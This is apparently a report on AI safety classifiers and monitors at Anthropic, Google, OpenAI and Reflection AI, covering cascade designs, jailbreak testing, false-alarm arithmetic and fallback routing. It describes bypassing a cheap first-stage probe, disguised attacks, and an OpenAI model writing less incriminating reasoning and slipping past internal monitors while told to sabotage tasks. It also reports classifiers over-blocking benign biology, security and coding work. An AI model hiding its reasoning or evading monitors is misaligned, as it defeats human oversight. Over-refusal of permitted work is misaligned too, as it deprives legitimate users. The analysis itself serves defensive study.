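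If a probe that uses 0.1 units of compute replaces the screening model and escalates 5.5 percent of traffic, the average is 0.1 + 0.055 × 100, or 5.6 units. That is about an eighth of the compute the first cascade uses, and Anthropic measured roughly the same reduction in practice. It also reports using about 40 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, though part of that reduction came from an updated version of the classifier that handles escalated traffic, which had already cut compute by a factor of three.

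A low-compute first stage may also give attackers a new target. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier Anthropic work on probes by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, warns that an attacker who can get the first stage to classify a prompt as harmless with high confidence will bypass the second. A weakness in the probe that is small on ordinary data could matter a great deal if attackers learned to exploit it.

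### Combining the two scores

The production version of Constitutional Classifiers++ guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe monitors every exchange, and when its score passes a threshold, a classifier adapted from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well. The system then combines their logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \cdot z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45 \cdot z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final logit is −0.25 and the probability is 0.44. If the classifier's logit is 1 instead, they are 1.55 and 0.82. The probe can't block anything by itself, but its score still contributes to the final logit after the second stage has run.

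Combining the scores helps because the two classifiers make different mistakes. On the recorded attacks, the probe's scores correlated less strongly with the Haiku-based classifier's scores than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and text classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The researchers picked the weights that worked best on the comparison data itself, which makes the result look somewhat better than it should. But equal weights did nearly as well, so the benefit probably doesn't depend on careful tuning.

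Anthropic tried the system from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 in a shadow deployment, where it scored live requests without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of requests to the second stage. The full system would have refused 0.05 percent of all requests, so more than 99 percent of the escalated ones would have gone through.

The table compares this system with the three designs that came before it. "Separate classifiers" is Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the 2025 design.

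| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 queries | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

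The saving in compute is the most convincing result. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1 percent of the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7 percent for the 2025 system.

Anthropic describes the 0.05 percent refusal rate as an 87 percent drop from the 0.38 percent in 2025. Compared with the rebuilt version of the older design, which refused 0.073 percent of production traffic, the drop is about a third. The exchange classifier and the first cascade both refused fewer requests than the final system. The 0.05 percent includes all refused requests, even any that were harmful.

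The evidence on jailbreaks is encouraging but limited. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. At the exchange classifier's rate they would have found about two, and that difference is too small to show that the production system is harder to break than the exchange classifier.

Anthropic also says that nobody found a universal jailbreak, which is true if such an attack has to work on all eight questions. Elsewhere in the paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues define the term more loosely, as an attack that works on most of the questions in a field. The one high-risk vulnerability worked on at least six of the eight, so it seems to meet this definition. The first cascade is another reason for caution. No participant in Anthropic's bounty programme found an attack on it that worked for all eight questions, but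 experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks, with considerable effort and automated tools.

### Probes on very long prompts

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the findings informed probes that Google has since deployed in its public Gemini products. The paper's probes read only the activations from the prompt, so they can't distinguish a harmful answer from a refusal.

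The main difficulty was prompt length. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a harmful request may be one sentence in a huge codebase. If a probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, that sentence barely affects the result. If it takes the highest score of any token, it will detect the sentence, but every additional harmless token increases the chance of a false alarm.

As a compromise, the researchers chose a probe that calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. A short harmful passage can trigger it, but a single odd token usually can't. The table compares this probe with two others and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to act as a text classifier.

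| Classifier | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks missed after an AI model disguised them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe using the average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Probe using the highest scores | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.5% |
| Selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The selected probe handled long prompts about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the researchers trained it only on short ones. Training a probe directly on long prompts also worked but cost 22 times as much. However, the selected probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers acknowledge that their methods do little to stop attackers who adapt.

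Kramár and colleagues rank the classifiers by a weighted error rate that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. In their results table, one of their probes has an error of 2.50 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They write that this probe beat every language model they tested, but the uncertainties are large, and "comparable" is a fairer description. That is still impressive, given that the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run.

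The probe can decide more on its own in Google's cascade than in Anthropic's. The system accepts prompts that score below a lower threshold, flags those that score above an upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8 percent of prompts going to Gemini, the cascade made fewer errors than the probe or Gemini alone, though the error bars again overlapped. A cheaper setting still did better than Gemini alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

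### Finding the harmful part of a conversation

A label for a whole exchange doesn't show where the harm is. If a user asks for malware and the model refuses, the classifier's score should be high during the request and fall during the refusal, so that the system lets the refusal through. If the model later complies, the score should rise again in time for the system to stop the harmful output.

In November 2026, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at the AI company Reflection AI published *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, which describes a probe built for this purpose. They divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and labelled each chunk separately. They then trained the probe on more than a million of these chunks. The conversations came mostly from agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools.

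The probe has about 350,000 parameters and is more complex than a linear probe. It updates an internal summary of the conversation at each token, so the same command can receive a different score depending on what came before it. A linear probe keeps no such summary, although the main model's activations reflect some of the earlier text.

The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5 percent of a set of difficult harmless conversations. At that threshold, it detected 93.1 percent of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7 percent for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. Running the probe on an extra graphics processor slowed the main model's output by 0.6 percent when 64 people used it at once.

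This result is surprising because probes in earlier work were usually less accurate than language models. The labels may explain part of the gap. A language model assigned them by working through a series of policy questions, and it left a chunk unlabelled if uncertainty about the answers could change the verdict. The test therefore excluded many borderline cases. The probe was also trained on labels produced this way, which probably gave it an advantage over Kimi K3.

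Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that testers had developed against Reflection AI's model, Beam. They estimate that the probe would have cut their success rate from 8.27 percent to 0.56 percent. As with Anthropic's recorded exchanges, a replay can't show how well the probe would work against attackers trying to defeat it.

### OpenAI's monitors for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6

The first stage of OpenAI's cascade for GPT-5.6 checks only the topic of a conversation, whereas Anthropic's probe checks for signs of harm. A student's question about how viruses copy themselves concerns biology, so it should go to the second stage, a safety reasoner, which can then let the answer through. This design sends more harmless traffic to the compute-intensive second stage, but an attacker has to hide the subject of the conversation, which may be harder than making a dangerous request about biology look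 innocent.

All three GPT-5.6 models have a topic classifier of the kind OpenAI used for earlier models. Sol and Terra, the two more capable models, also have topic classifiers that read activations. A flag from any of these classifiers sends the conversation to the safety reasoner. The activation classifiers that can pause a reply run only on Sol and Terra, and OpenAI reserves them for higher-risk uses.

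OpenAI gives separate recall figures for prompts and for the model's replies, in addition to the overall figures:

| Field | Prompt | Reply | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Checking replies worked better than checking prompts in both fields. OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated overall recall, but presumably a case counts as detected if the system flags either the prompt or the reply. If so, checking prompts as well as replies added 5.1 percentage points to recall in biology and only 0.8 in cybersecurity. If the two checks had missed cases independently of each other, overall recall would have been about 99 percent in biology and 95 percent in cybersecurity.

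Prompt and reply checks seem to miss mostly the same cybersecurity cases. One likely reason is that the deciding fact, such as whether the system's owner gave permission, often appears in neither the prompt nor the reply.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's or Google's. OpenAI built its test from real borderline conversations, cases from its own investigations and artificial examples, while the other companies used different attacks and set their thresholds differently.

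OpenAI kept the same design for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. Astra's monitors now read more context for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra itself also refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from those accounts.

A second monitor that OpenAI added to Astra looks for signs that the model is doing something the user didn't ask for, such as deleting files or moving sensitive data without permission. It reads the conversation, the model's actions and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The monitor runs alongside the model and can pause or end a task, but some harmful actions may happen before the monitor responds.

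Written reasoning can reveal a plan that the actions alone would not. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, monitors that read its reasoning were much more reliable than monitors that read only its actions. That advantage depends on the model continuing to write such plans down. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers instructed Astra to sabotage certain tasks without being caught, it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI concluded that it also needs ways to check its models without relying on the chain of thought.

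## Thresholds, rare harms and false alarms

When harmful exchanges are rare, a classifier can judge nearly every exchange correctly and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Even a tiny error rate on the harmless majority can produce more false flags than there are harmful exchanges.

### The base-rate calculation

Suppose a provider handles a million exchanges, 100 of them harmful. A classifier with a recall of 95 percent flags 95 of the 100. If its false positive rate is 0.1 percent, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Only 95 of its roughly 1,095 flags are correct, a precision of about 9 percent.

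The general formula is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r \cdot b}{r \cdot b + f \cdot (1 - b)}$$

where $r$ is the recall, $b$ is the base rate and $f$ is the false positive rate. The table shows what happens to the example when these numbers change.

| Case | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False positive rate falls to 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
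| False positive rate falls to 0.01%, recall falls to 70% | 70 | 100 | 41% |
| 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100 | 950 | 999 | 49% |

Perfect recall hardly changes the precision, but cutting the false positive rate tenfold raises it to almost half. A provider that makes this cut by raising the threshold may miss 30 harmful exchanges instead of 5, as in the fourth row. The last row shows the original classifier with only its users changed.

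When a harm is rare, about half the flags are correct if the false positive rate equals the recall multiplied by the base rate. For a harm that occurs once in a million exchanges, the false positive rate would therefore have to be about one in a million. A rate that low is hard to verify. If a classifier raised no false alarms on 3,000 harmless examples, a tester could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that its false positive rate was below about 0.1 percent.

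Precision on a test set can also be badly misleading. If half the examples were harmful, the classifier from the starting case would have 99.9 percent precision, because there would be so few harmless examples to flag by mistake.

A two-stage cascade reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose the first stage escalates 5.5 percent of the million exchanges, including 95 of the harmful ones. The second stage checks those 55,000 exchanges, of which about 1 in 580 is harmful, compared with 1 in 10,000 in the original traffic. It can wrongly flag 0.18 percent of what it checks and still raise only about 100 false alarms. But the harmless exchanges that reach it already looked suspicious, so they are harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

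### How rare harmful content is

OpenAI uses a method it calls deployment simulation to estimate how often a new model will break its content policies. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, removed the last reply and had Sol write a new one. An automated system then labelled the new replies. The conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI excluded any with images or other media.

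From this, OpenAI estimated that about 86 of every million turns with Sol would violate its harassment policy, close to the 100 in the worked example. The estimates were about 700 per million for disallowed sexual content and about 200 per million for disallowed mental health responses.

These figures count bad replies, not bad requests. If a user asks for a cruel message to send to a colleague and Sol declines, the turn doesn't count, so the share of requests that ask for something forbidden could be much higher. The figures also describe what the model would write without a classifier to block it, so they are closer to the base rate for a classifier that reads replies than for one that reads prompts.

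The labelling system also has a base-rate problem. If it wrongly marked 4 in every 100,000 harmless replies as harassment, nearly half of the 8.6 per 100,000 would be mistakes. OpenAI warns that its labels may be imprecise, especially for rare behaviour. It also compared simulated GPT-5.5 traffic with real GPT-5.5 traffic, and the rates typically differed by a factor of about 1.2. This suggests the simulation is reasonably accurate, but the comparison wouldn't reveal labelling errors that affected simulated and real traffic equally.

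Serious attempts to build a biological weapon are presumably far rarer than harassment. For harms that rare, nearly everything any realistic classifier flagged would be a false alarm, or at best a request that only resembled a dangerous one. The production system that Anthropic tried out in December 2025 would have refused only 0.05 percent of requests, or 500 in a million. Even so, if 100 requests in a million were harmful, its precision would have been at most 20 percent.

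### False alarms add up over a session

A false positive rate of 0.1 percent sounds negligible to someone who sends one request. Over $n$ requests, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

if the errors are independent. For a session of 50 harmless requests, this gives 4.9 percent, or about one session in 20. For an AI agent that makes 500 requests while it works through a codebase, it gives 39 percent.

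False alarms are likely to cluster in particular sessions, because a person's work keeps returning to the same subject and flagged text stays in the conversation, where it can trigger the classifier again. At a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 requests, a thousand sessions of 50 requests each would produce about 50 false alarms. If these were spread at random, they would affect about 49 sessions. If they came in groups of five, they would affect only 10 sessions, but each of those would be close to unusable.

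A low average rate of intervention can hide a high rate for a few users. Anthropic estimated that its safeguards against the development of rival models would affect about 0.03 percent of Fable 5's traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organisations (quoted in Willison, 2026). If those organisations sent 0.1 percent of all traffic and accounted for all the interventions, the safeguards would affect 30 percent of their requests.

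### Why a provider blocks harmless requests on purpose

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let $H$ be the cost of answering a harmful request and $B$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. If $p$ is the probability that a request is harmful, blocking it costs less on average when

$$p > \frac{B}{B + H}$$

If a harmful answer is 9 times as bad as a needless block, the provider should block any request with more than a 10 percent chance of being harmful. If it is 999 times as bad, the cutoff falls to 0.1 percent, and the provider should block even a request that is 99.8 percent likely to be harmless.

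A provider can't simply set the classifier's threshold to this number, because a score is not always the true probability that a request is harmful. Suppose a team trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, and a request scores 0.9. Among the training examples, 9 in 10 requests with that score were harmful. In live traffic where only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, a request with the same score would have about a 0.09 percent chance of being harmful.

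Anthropic's safety margin fits this reasoning, although the company explains it without assigning costs. Anthropic says a cybersecurity request "has to look very clearly safe" to get past Fable 5's classifiers. Of the four groups into which the company sorts these requests, the classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits. They should allow benign work, such as debugging and responding to a security incident.

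The margin falls mostly in the remaining group, low-risk dual use, which includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic expected to allow many of these requests but still blocked "a large fraction" of them to let fewer high-risk requests through.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A wording that shifts the classifier's score slightly will probably unblock only mild requests near the threshold. An attacker who wants help with ransomware would need a wording that shifts the score much further.

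This policy makes the term "false positive" ambiguous. If Fable 5 blocks a researcher testing an encryption protocol, the classifier may have done what Anthropic trained it to do, but the researcher will still call the block a mistake. A provider can reduce such complaints by building a more accurate classifier or by deciding to allow that kind of work.

### Fable 5's classifiers from June to September

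When Fable 5 launched on June 9, 2026, its safeguards triggered in less than 5 percent of sessions on average, according to Anthropic. In those cases, the older Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead. The 5 percent figure includes both correct blocks and false alarms, and Anthropic didn't give the average session length. If requests were flagged independently, a 5 percent session rate would mean that about 0.1 percent of requests were flagged in 50-request sessions, or about 0.5 percent in 10-request sessions.

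The rate was much higher in some fields. Anthropic had chosen to launch with most biology and chemistry requests falling back, so a biologist could expect a fallback in almost any working session.

Refusals can lower a model's benchmark score even on questions as harmless as the science questions in GPQA Diamond. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell from 93.18 percent to 55.56 percent, and from second place to 94th, when refusals counted as wrong answers.

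The article also covers Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents, on which Opus 4.8 took over the blocked tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6 percent, and the combined rate was 22.0 percent. These rates imply that the safeguards diverted about 15 percent of the tasks. The combined rate was only 0.8 points below Fable 5's own, so a false alarm does much less harm when a good model takes over.

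The first major change was the stricter cybersecurity classifier of June 30, which Anthropic trained to block the technique Amazon's researchers had reported. By Anthropic's account, the technique had reached only into the safety margin. Every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

The new classifier's success rate of more than 99 percent measures only its recall for that one attack. Anthropic didn't publish how much false alarms increased in routine coding and debugging, which it lists among the benign uses it doesn't intend to block. If the false alarm rate on such work had doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the chance of at least one interruption in a session of 50 requests would have risen from 4.9 to 9.5 percent.

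In August, by contrast, Anthropic rewrote its biology rules, which cut fallbacks by about 85 percent in its tests. It expected users to notice the difference mainly on everyday questions, such as what a blood test result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model.

The 85 percent figure doesn't measure how often the new classifier misses harmful requests. Suppose the old classifier produced 1,000 fallbacks in a test, 10 of them on harmful requests, and the new one produces 150. The reduction is 85 percent whether those 150 include all 10 harmful requests or only 4. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no number. It also didn't publish the fallback rate before the change, so outsiders can't calculate how many false alarms remain.

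OpenAI's results for the GPT-5.6 models show why both numbers matter. They measure the models' own responses to biology requests, without any classifier, but the trade-off is similar. GPT-5.4 wrongly refused 30.4 percent of harmless requests in one test set, while GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly refused 1.1 percent. On the most severe requests, the share of unsafe answers rose from 3.9 to 5.7 percent. With both numbers, readers can judge this trade-off, which many would accept and some would not.

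In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with another cybersecurity classifier. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 percent fewer false positives, and around 60 percent fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. These are different quantities, because interventions include correct blocks. Part of the drop came from a policy change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Requests that used to be blocked in the margin are now allowed, which lowers the figures even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders.

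The same announcement restates the August result as 85 percent fewer triggers on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. This is narrower than 85 percent fewer biology fallbacks overall, and the two claims would match only if nearly all the fallbacks in Anthropic's tests had come from such questions.

Cybersecurity probably still has more false alarms than biology. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before any output, but only in biology, the development of advanced language models, and distillation (copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers). It says these three categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. It also tells people who use Fable models for routine security work to expect high fallback rates.

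### OpenAI's tenfold increase

OpenAI also became stricter in the summer of 2026. It says GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that this can hinder harmless users.

A "potentially harmful" request may be harmless. Suppose there are 100 truly harmful requests in some period, and the old safeguards blocked 50 of them along with 50 harmless ones. If the new safeguards block 1,000 requests, at most 100 can be truly harmful, so at least 900 are not. Most of the additional blocked requests must be borderline or harmless, unless the old safeguards missed more than nine tenths of the harmful activity or attackers became much more active.

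OpenAI also found that the safety reasoner performed about as well as its predecessor in offline tests, so the tenfold increase in blocking probably comes mostly from checking more content and using a more cautious threshold. This may still be a sensible choice, but the increase doesn't show how much safer the system became, and OpenAI didn't publish the share of blocks that were correct.

### The dispute over broad blocking

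Anthropic mainly argues that a broad classifier let it release Fable 5 sooner. Refining the biology classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. The company also judged that Fable 5 could give malicious actors abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, and that skilled actors would disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. If the disguise is good enough, a classifier can block dangerous requests only by also blocking the ordinary ones that look like them.

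There is some evidence that trained scientists have used AI systems to further biological weapons research. *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* (Campbell, 2026) reports on misuse cases that Anthropic published in September. A trained scientist's requests are likely to look professional, so a narrow classifier would tend to miss them.

The complaints came from people whose ordinary work fell inside the blocked area. Rob Patro maintains salmon, a widely used program that measures gene activity from RNA sequencing data. On the day Fable 5 launched, he wanted to rewrite the program in Rust, a programming language. Patro (2026) recounts in *Fable is not a useful model* that he wrote a detailed plan with testing instructions, and the safeguards immediately flagged it and offered to send it to Opus 4.8. He had already converted several of his laboratory's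 other programs with Opus models.

Patro's request was about software, and the new version was meant to do the same job as the old one. The biology classifier may have reacted to the genetics terms in his plan. If so, this was a false alarm even by Anthropic's standards, and it affected someone whose every request about that program would contain the same terms.

Security workers had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, found that Fable 5 passed his routine incident response and forensic work to Opus 4.8, according to a CSO article reposted by longform.social. Anthropic's later list of benign uses includes incident response. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models, not just Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Expanding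 Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can block legitimate defensive work.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) in June that users might see more false positives while the company adapted its classifiers to new threats, and that it was working to reduce them. Some critics wanted more than greater accuracy. When Anthropic agreed to make its safeguards against rival model development visible, Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop that category of refusals entirely.

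The two sides disagree about both $H$ and $B$ in the cost formula. Blocking a request prevents less harm if the attacker can get the same answer from another model, as was true of the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. A needless block does more damage if it stops someone from fixing a flaw that an attacker later exploits. OpenAI's tests suggest that current models are better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at attacking well-defended systems, and the company concludes that broad access to dual-use security skills does more good than harm for now.

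The case for a wide margin is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. A biological attack could kill a great many people, while a researcher whose request falls back to Opus usually loses some quality or time. In cybersecurity, a wide margin inconveniences some people who would otherwise be preventing attacks. The argument in biology supports blocking work that could help make a weapon, but it is much weaker for questions about blood tests, which Fable 5's safeguards also caught for its first two months.

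## What happens to a flagged request

How much a false alarm hurts a user depends on what the provider does with the flagged request. A biologist whose question goes to a slightly weaker model may lose little, but one who loses access to the account can't use the system at all. The provider's choice also affects how much harm a correct flag prevents and whether users can tell that their request was flagged.

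### Six possible actions

A provider can block a request, so that the user gets no answer or only part of one. It can pause the answer while a slower system checks it. It can pass the request to another model, or degrade the answer by deliberately making the same model's reply less useful. It can have staff review the exchange, usually after the model has replied. It can also suspend the account or cut off its access to a particular model.

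| Action | Harm prevented | Cost to a wrongly flagged user | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | All the harm the answer could do, unless the user rewords the request or goes elsewhere | No answer | A missing or cut-off reply, usually with a notice |
| Pause for a second check | As much as a block, if the second check catches the harm | A delay | A reply that stalls, usually with a notice |
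| Answer with another model | Only the harm that the second model can't also do | A weaker answer, or just a different one | A notice or label, if the provider adds one |
| Degrade the answer | Some, and an attacker may not realise why the answer failed | A poor answer that the user may trust | Nothing |
| Human review | Little from the first request, more from later ones | Some privacy | Often nothing, unless a warning follows |
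| Suspend | Everything the account would have done, until its owner opens another | All access, including for unrelated work | Loss of access |

A pause inconveniences a wrongly flagged user the least, provided the second check is accurate. When a GPT-5.6 answer paused in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user saw a notice about additional safety checks and could retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, according to OpenAI. Luna is faster but less capable, and it didn't use these checks, so the user could wait for a better answer or get a weaker one immediately. A later version of OpenAI's guidance, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, says that the notice alone doesn't mean the user broke a rule.

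A flag's effect can depend on the product. Notebookcheck reported that when a check on GPT-6 Astra flags an action in ChatGPT or Codex, the user can review the action before the task continues, but a task running through the API stops. Developers often run API tasks with nobody watching, so there may be no one to review the action. A false alarm several hours into such a task is much more disruptive than one in a chat.

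Human review can correct a classifier's mistakes, but it is slow and requires a stranger to read the conversation. A mistaken suspension does the most damage. On June 5, 2026, OpenAI wrongly suspended some accounts and took about five hours to restore them, judging by the status updates in Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026).

### Why a milder action leads to more flags

A provider can afford to flag more requests when each false alarm costs less. Suppose a harmful answer costs 1,000 units if it comes from the strongest model and 100 if it comes from a weaker one. A needless block costs 1 unit, and a needless switch to the weaker model costs 0.1. If $p$ is the probability that a request is harmful, the expected costs are

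$$\text{answer: } 1000p \qquad \text{switch: } 100p + 0.1(1-p) \qquad \text{block: } 1-p$$

Switching is better than answering when $p$ is above about 1 in 9,000, and blocking is better than switching when $p$ is above about 1 in 110. If the provider could only answer or block, it would block when $p$ is above about 1 in 1,000.

The weaker model therefore changes the outcome for two groups of requests. Those with a risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 110 get an answer instead of a block. Those with a risk between 1 in 9,000 and 1 in 1,000 go to the weaker model instead of the strongest one. The second group is probably much larger, because most requests carry little risk.

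In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic called an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal".

### ChatGPT's routing of emotional messages

These drawbacks apply when the second model is weaker. Sometimes a provider switches models because it thinks the second one will handle the subject better, and then a false alarm should do the user almost no harm. OpenAI gave this reason for routing emotional conversations in ChatGPT to a different model, but many users didn't think the new answers were better.

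The dispute grew out of the history of GPT-4o, a model some users regarded as a friend. The Decoder reported that an update in spring 2025 made the model more flattering, and that it sometimes affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones, until OpenAI withdrew the update. When GPT-5 launched, people attached to GPT-4o complained that the new model was cold, and OpenAI made its tone warmer.

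In September 2025, OpenAI described a plan to route conversations showing "acute distress". GPT-4o users then noticed that other models were answering some of their messages. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed in a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025) that OpenAI was testing a safety router. His description was broader than the original plan and covered "sensitive and emotional topics", which the system might send to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care.

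The router judged each message separately, and a switch was temporary. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o might write about a bereavement and get a reply from GPT-5, then ask for a recipe and get one from GPT-4o. The voice would change at the most personal point in the conversation, where someone who valued GPT-4o's manner would mind it most.

Users also objected to how many messages the router diverted. In one user's tests, it often sent harmless emotional messages, and questions about the model's persona or awareness, to a model labelled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Other users reported similar results, according to The Decoder. These tests show that the router diverted messages well beyond those showing acute distress, but they don't measure how often it did so across ChatGPT.

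Some users felt patronised, and critics complained that the system didn't clearly separate protecting children from restricting adults. They also wanted to know when it switched models. Turley said ChatGPT would name the active model if asked, but users would only think to ask if they already suspected a switch.

By October, OpenAI had moved to sending flagged requests to GPT-5 Instant when the user had selected a non-reasoning model or GPT-5 Auto, which chooses how long to reason. OpenAI said that mental health experts had guided the updates, and that the updates helped ChatGPT calm conversations and direct people to crisis services.

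OpenAI's October account gives no figures for these benefits. In a useful test, both models would answer the same messages from people in distress, and clinicians would compare the replies without knowing which model wrote them. The test would also need to include messages from people who were merely sad or affectionate, because a router that is too sensitive would reroute them unnecessarily.

### Codex and the unannounced switch to GPT-5.2

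In February 2026, OpenAI began rerouting some requests from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2 because GPT-5.2 was less capable of harm. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability, a level at which a model could, for example, automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but couldn't rule it out, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

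At first, users could easily miss the switch. *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a forum post, describes a subscriber who had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning of February 12 when they noticed that it had become slower and felt different. The subscriber turned on Codex's logs and found that GPT-5.2 was answering. They were later switched to GPT-5.2 again, even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI.

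OpenAI did plan to tell users. In its documentation from the period, it described a notice in a test version of Codex's command-line tool and promised the same for its other products within days. Until then, the evidence was in the logs, which few people read unless something has already gone wrong. A programmer who didn't check them might have blamed a drop in quality on the model or their own instructions.

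OpenAI expected the safeguards to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and acknowledged that they might catch work unrelated to security. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post, lists false alarms that users reported during work on login systems, network protocols, browser cookies and the parsing of binary files. One user reported being flagged while reorganising user-interface code, and another while optimising a machine-learning model.

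Much of this code shares features with attack code. For instance, a program that handles login cookies contains many of the same terms as one that steals them. The interface and machine-learning cases are harder to explain. These are all user complaints, so they don't show how common the errors were.

Some users suspected a commercial motive. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user accused the company of using false cybersecurity flags to take back access to the model. OpenAI's notices would have let users count the switches and report the mistaken ones, though they would not have shown whether the motive was commercial.

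### How Fable's fallback works

Anthropic's fallback system now automatically handles refused requests, which developers using its API once had to handle by hand. In 2025, the API marked its response to a blocked request as a refusal but included no message for the user. Developers had to write their own message and remove the blocked turn before continuing, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* suggested that developers who often got refusals from Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.1 try changing their code to use the older Sonnet 4.

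With the Fable models, what happens to a flagged request depends on its subject. The table lists the outcomes for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, according to Anthropic.

| Subject | Result | Charge if blocked before any output |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building exploits or malware | Opus 4.8 answers | No |
| Biology and chemistry, including much work in virology, toxicology and drug design | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
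| A narrow set of tasks in developing advanced language models | Opus 5 answers | Yes |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Blocked, with no other model | Yes |

Flagged cybersecurity requests go to an older model than other flagged requests do. Anthropic's help page doesn't explain why, but the company sets each model's safeguards according to what the model can do, so it may consider Opus 5 too capable to be a safe substitute in that field. The Opus models also have their own classifiers, so a request that Fable's classifiers flag gets a weaker answer from Opus, or no answer if Opus's classifiers flag it too.

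The last row is stricter than it was in June. At launch, Anthropic sent suspected distillation attempts to Opus 4.8, but it now blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Innocent developers can trigger this block by asking the model to write its thinking in a scratchpad section before it answers, which is a common technique. Anthropic advises them to ask for a short explanation or the supporting evidence instead.

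#### Notice, persistence and the off switch

After a fallback in the Claude apps, the model menu stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user selects Fable again. ChatGPT's switch lasts for only a single message. Anthropic suggests editing the original request before returning to Fable so that it doesn't trigger another fallback.

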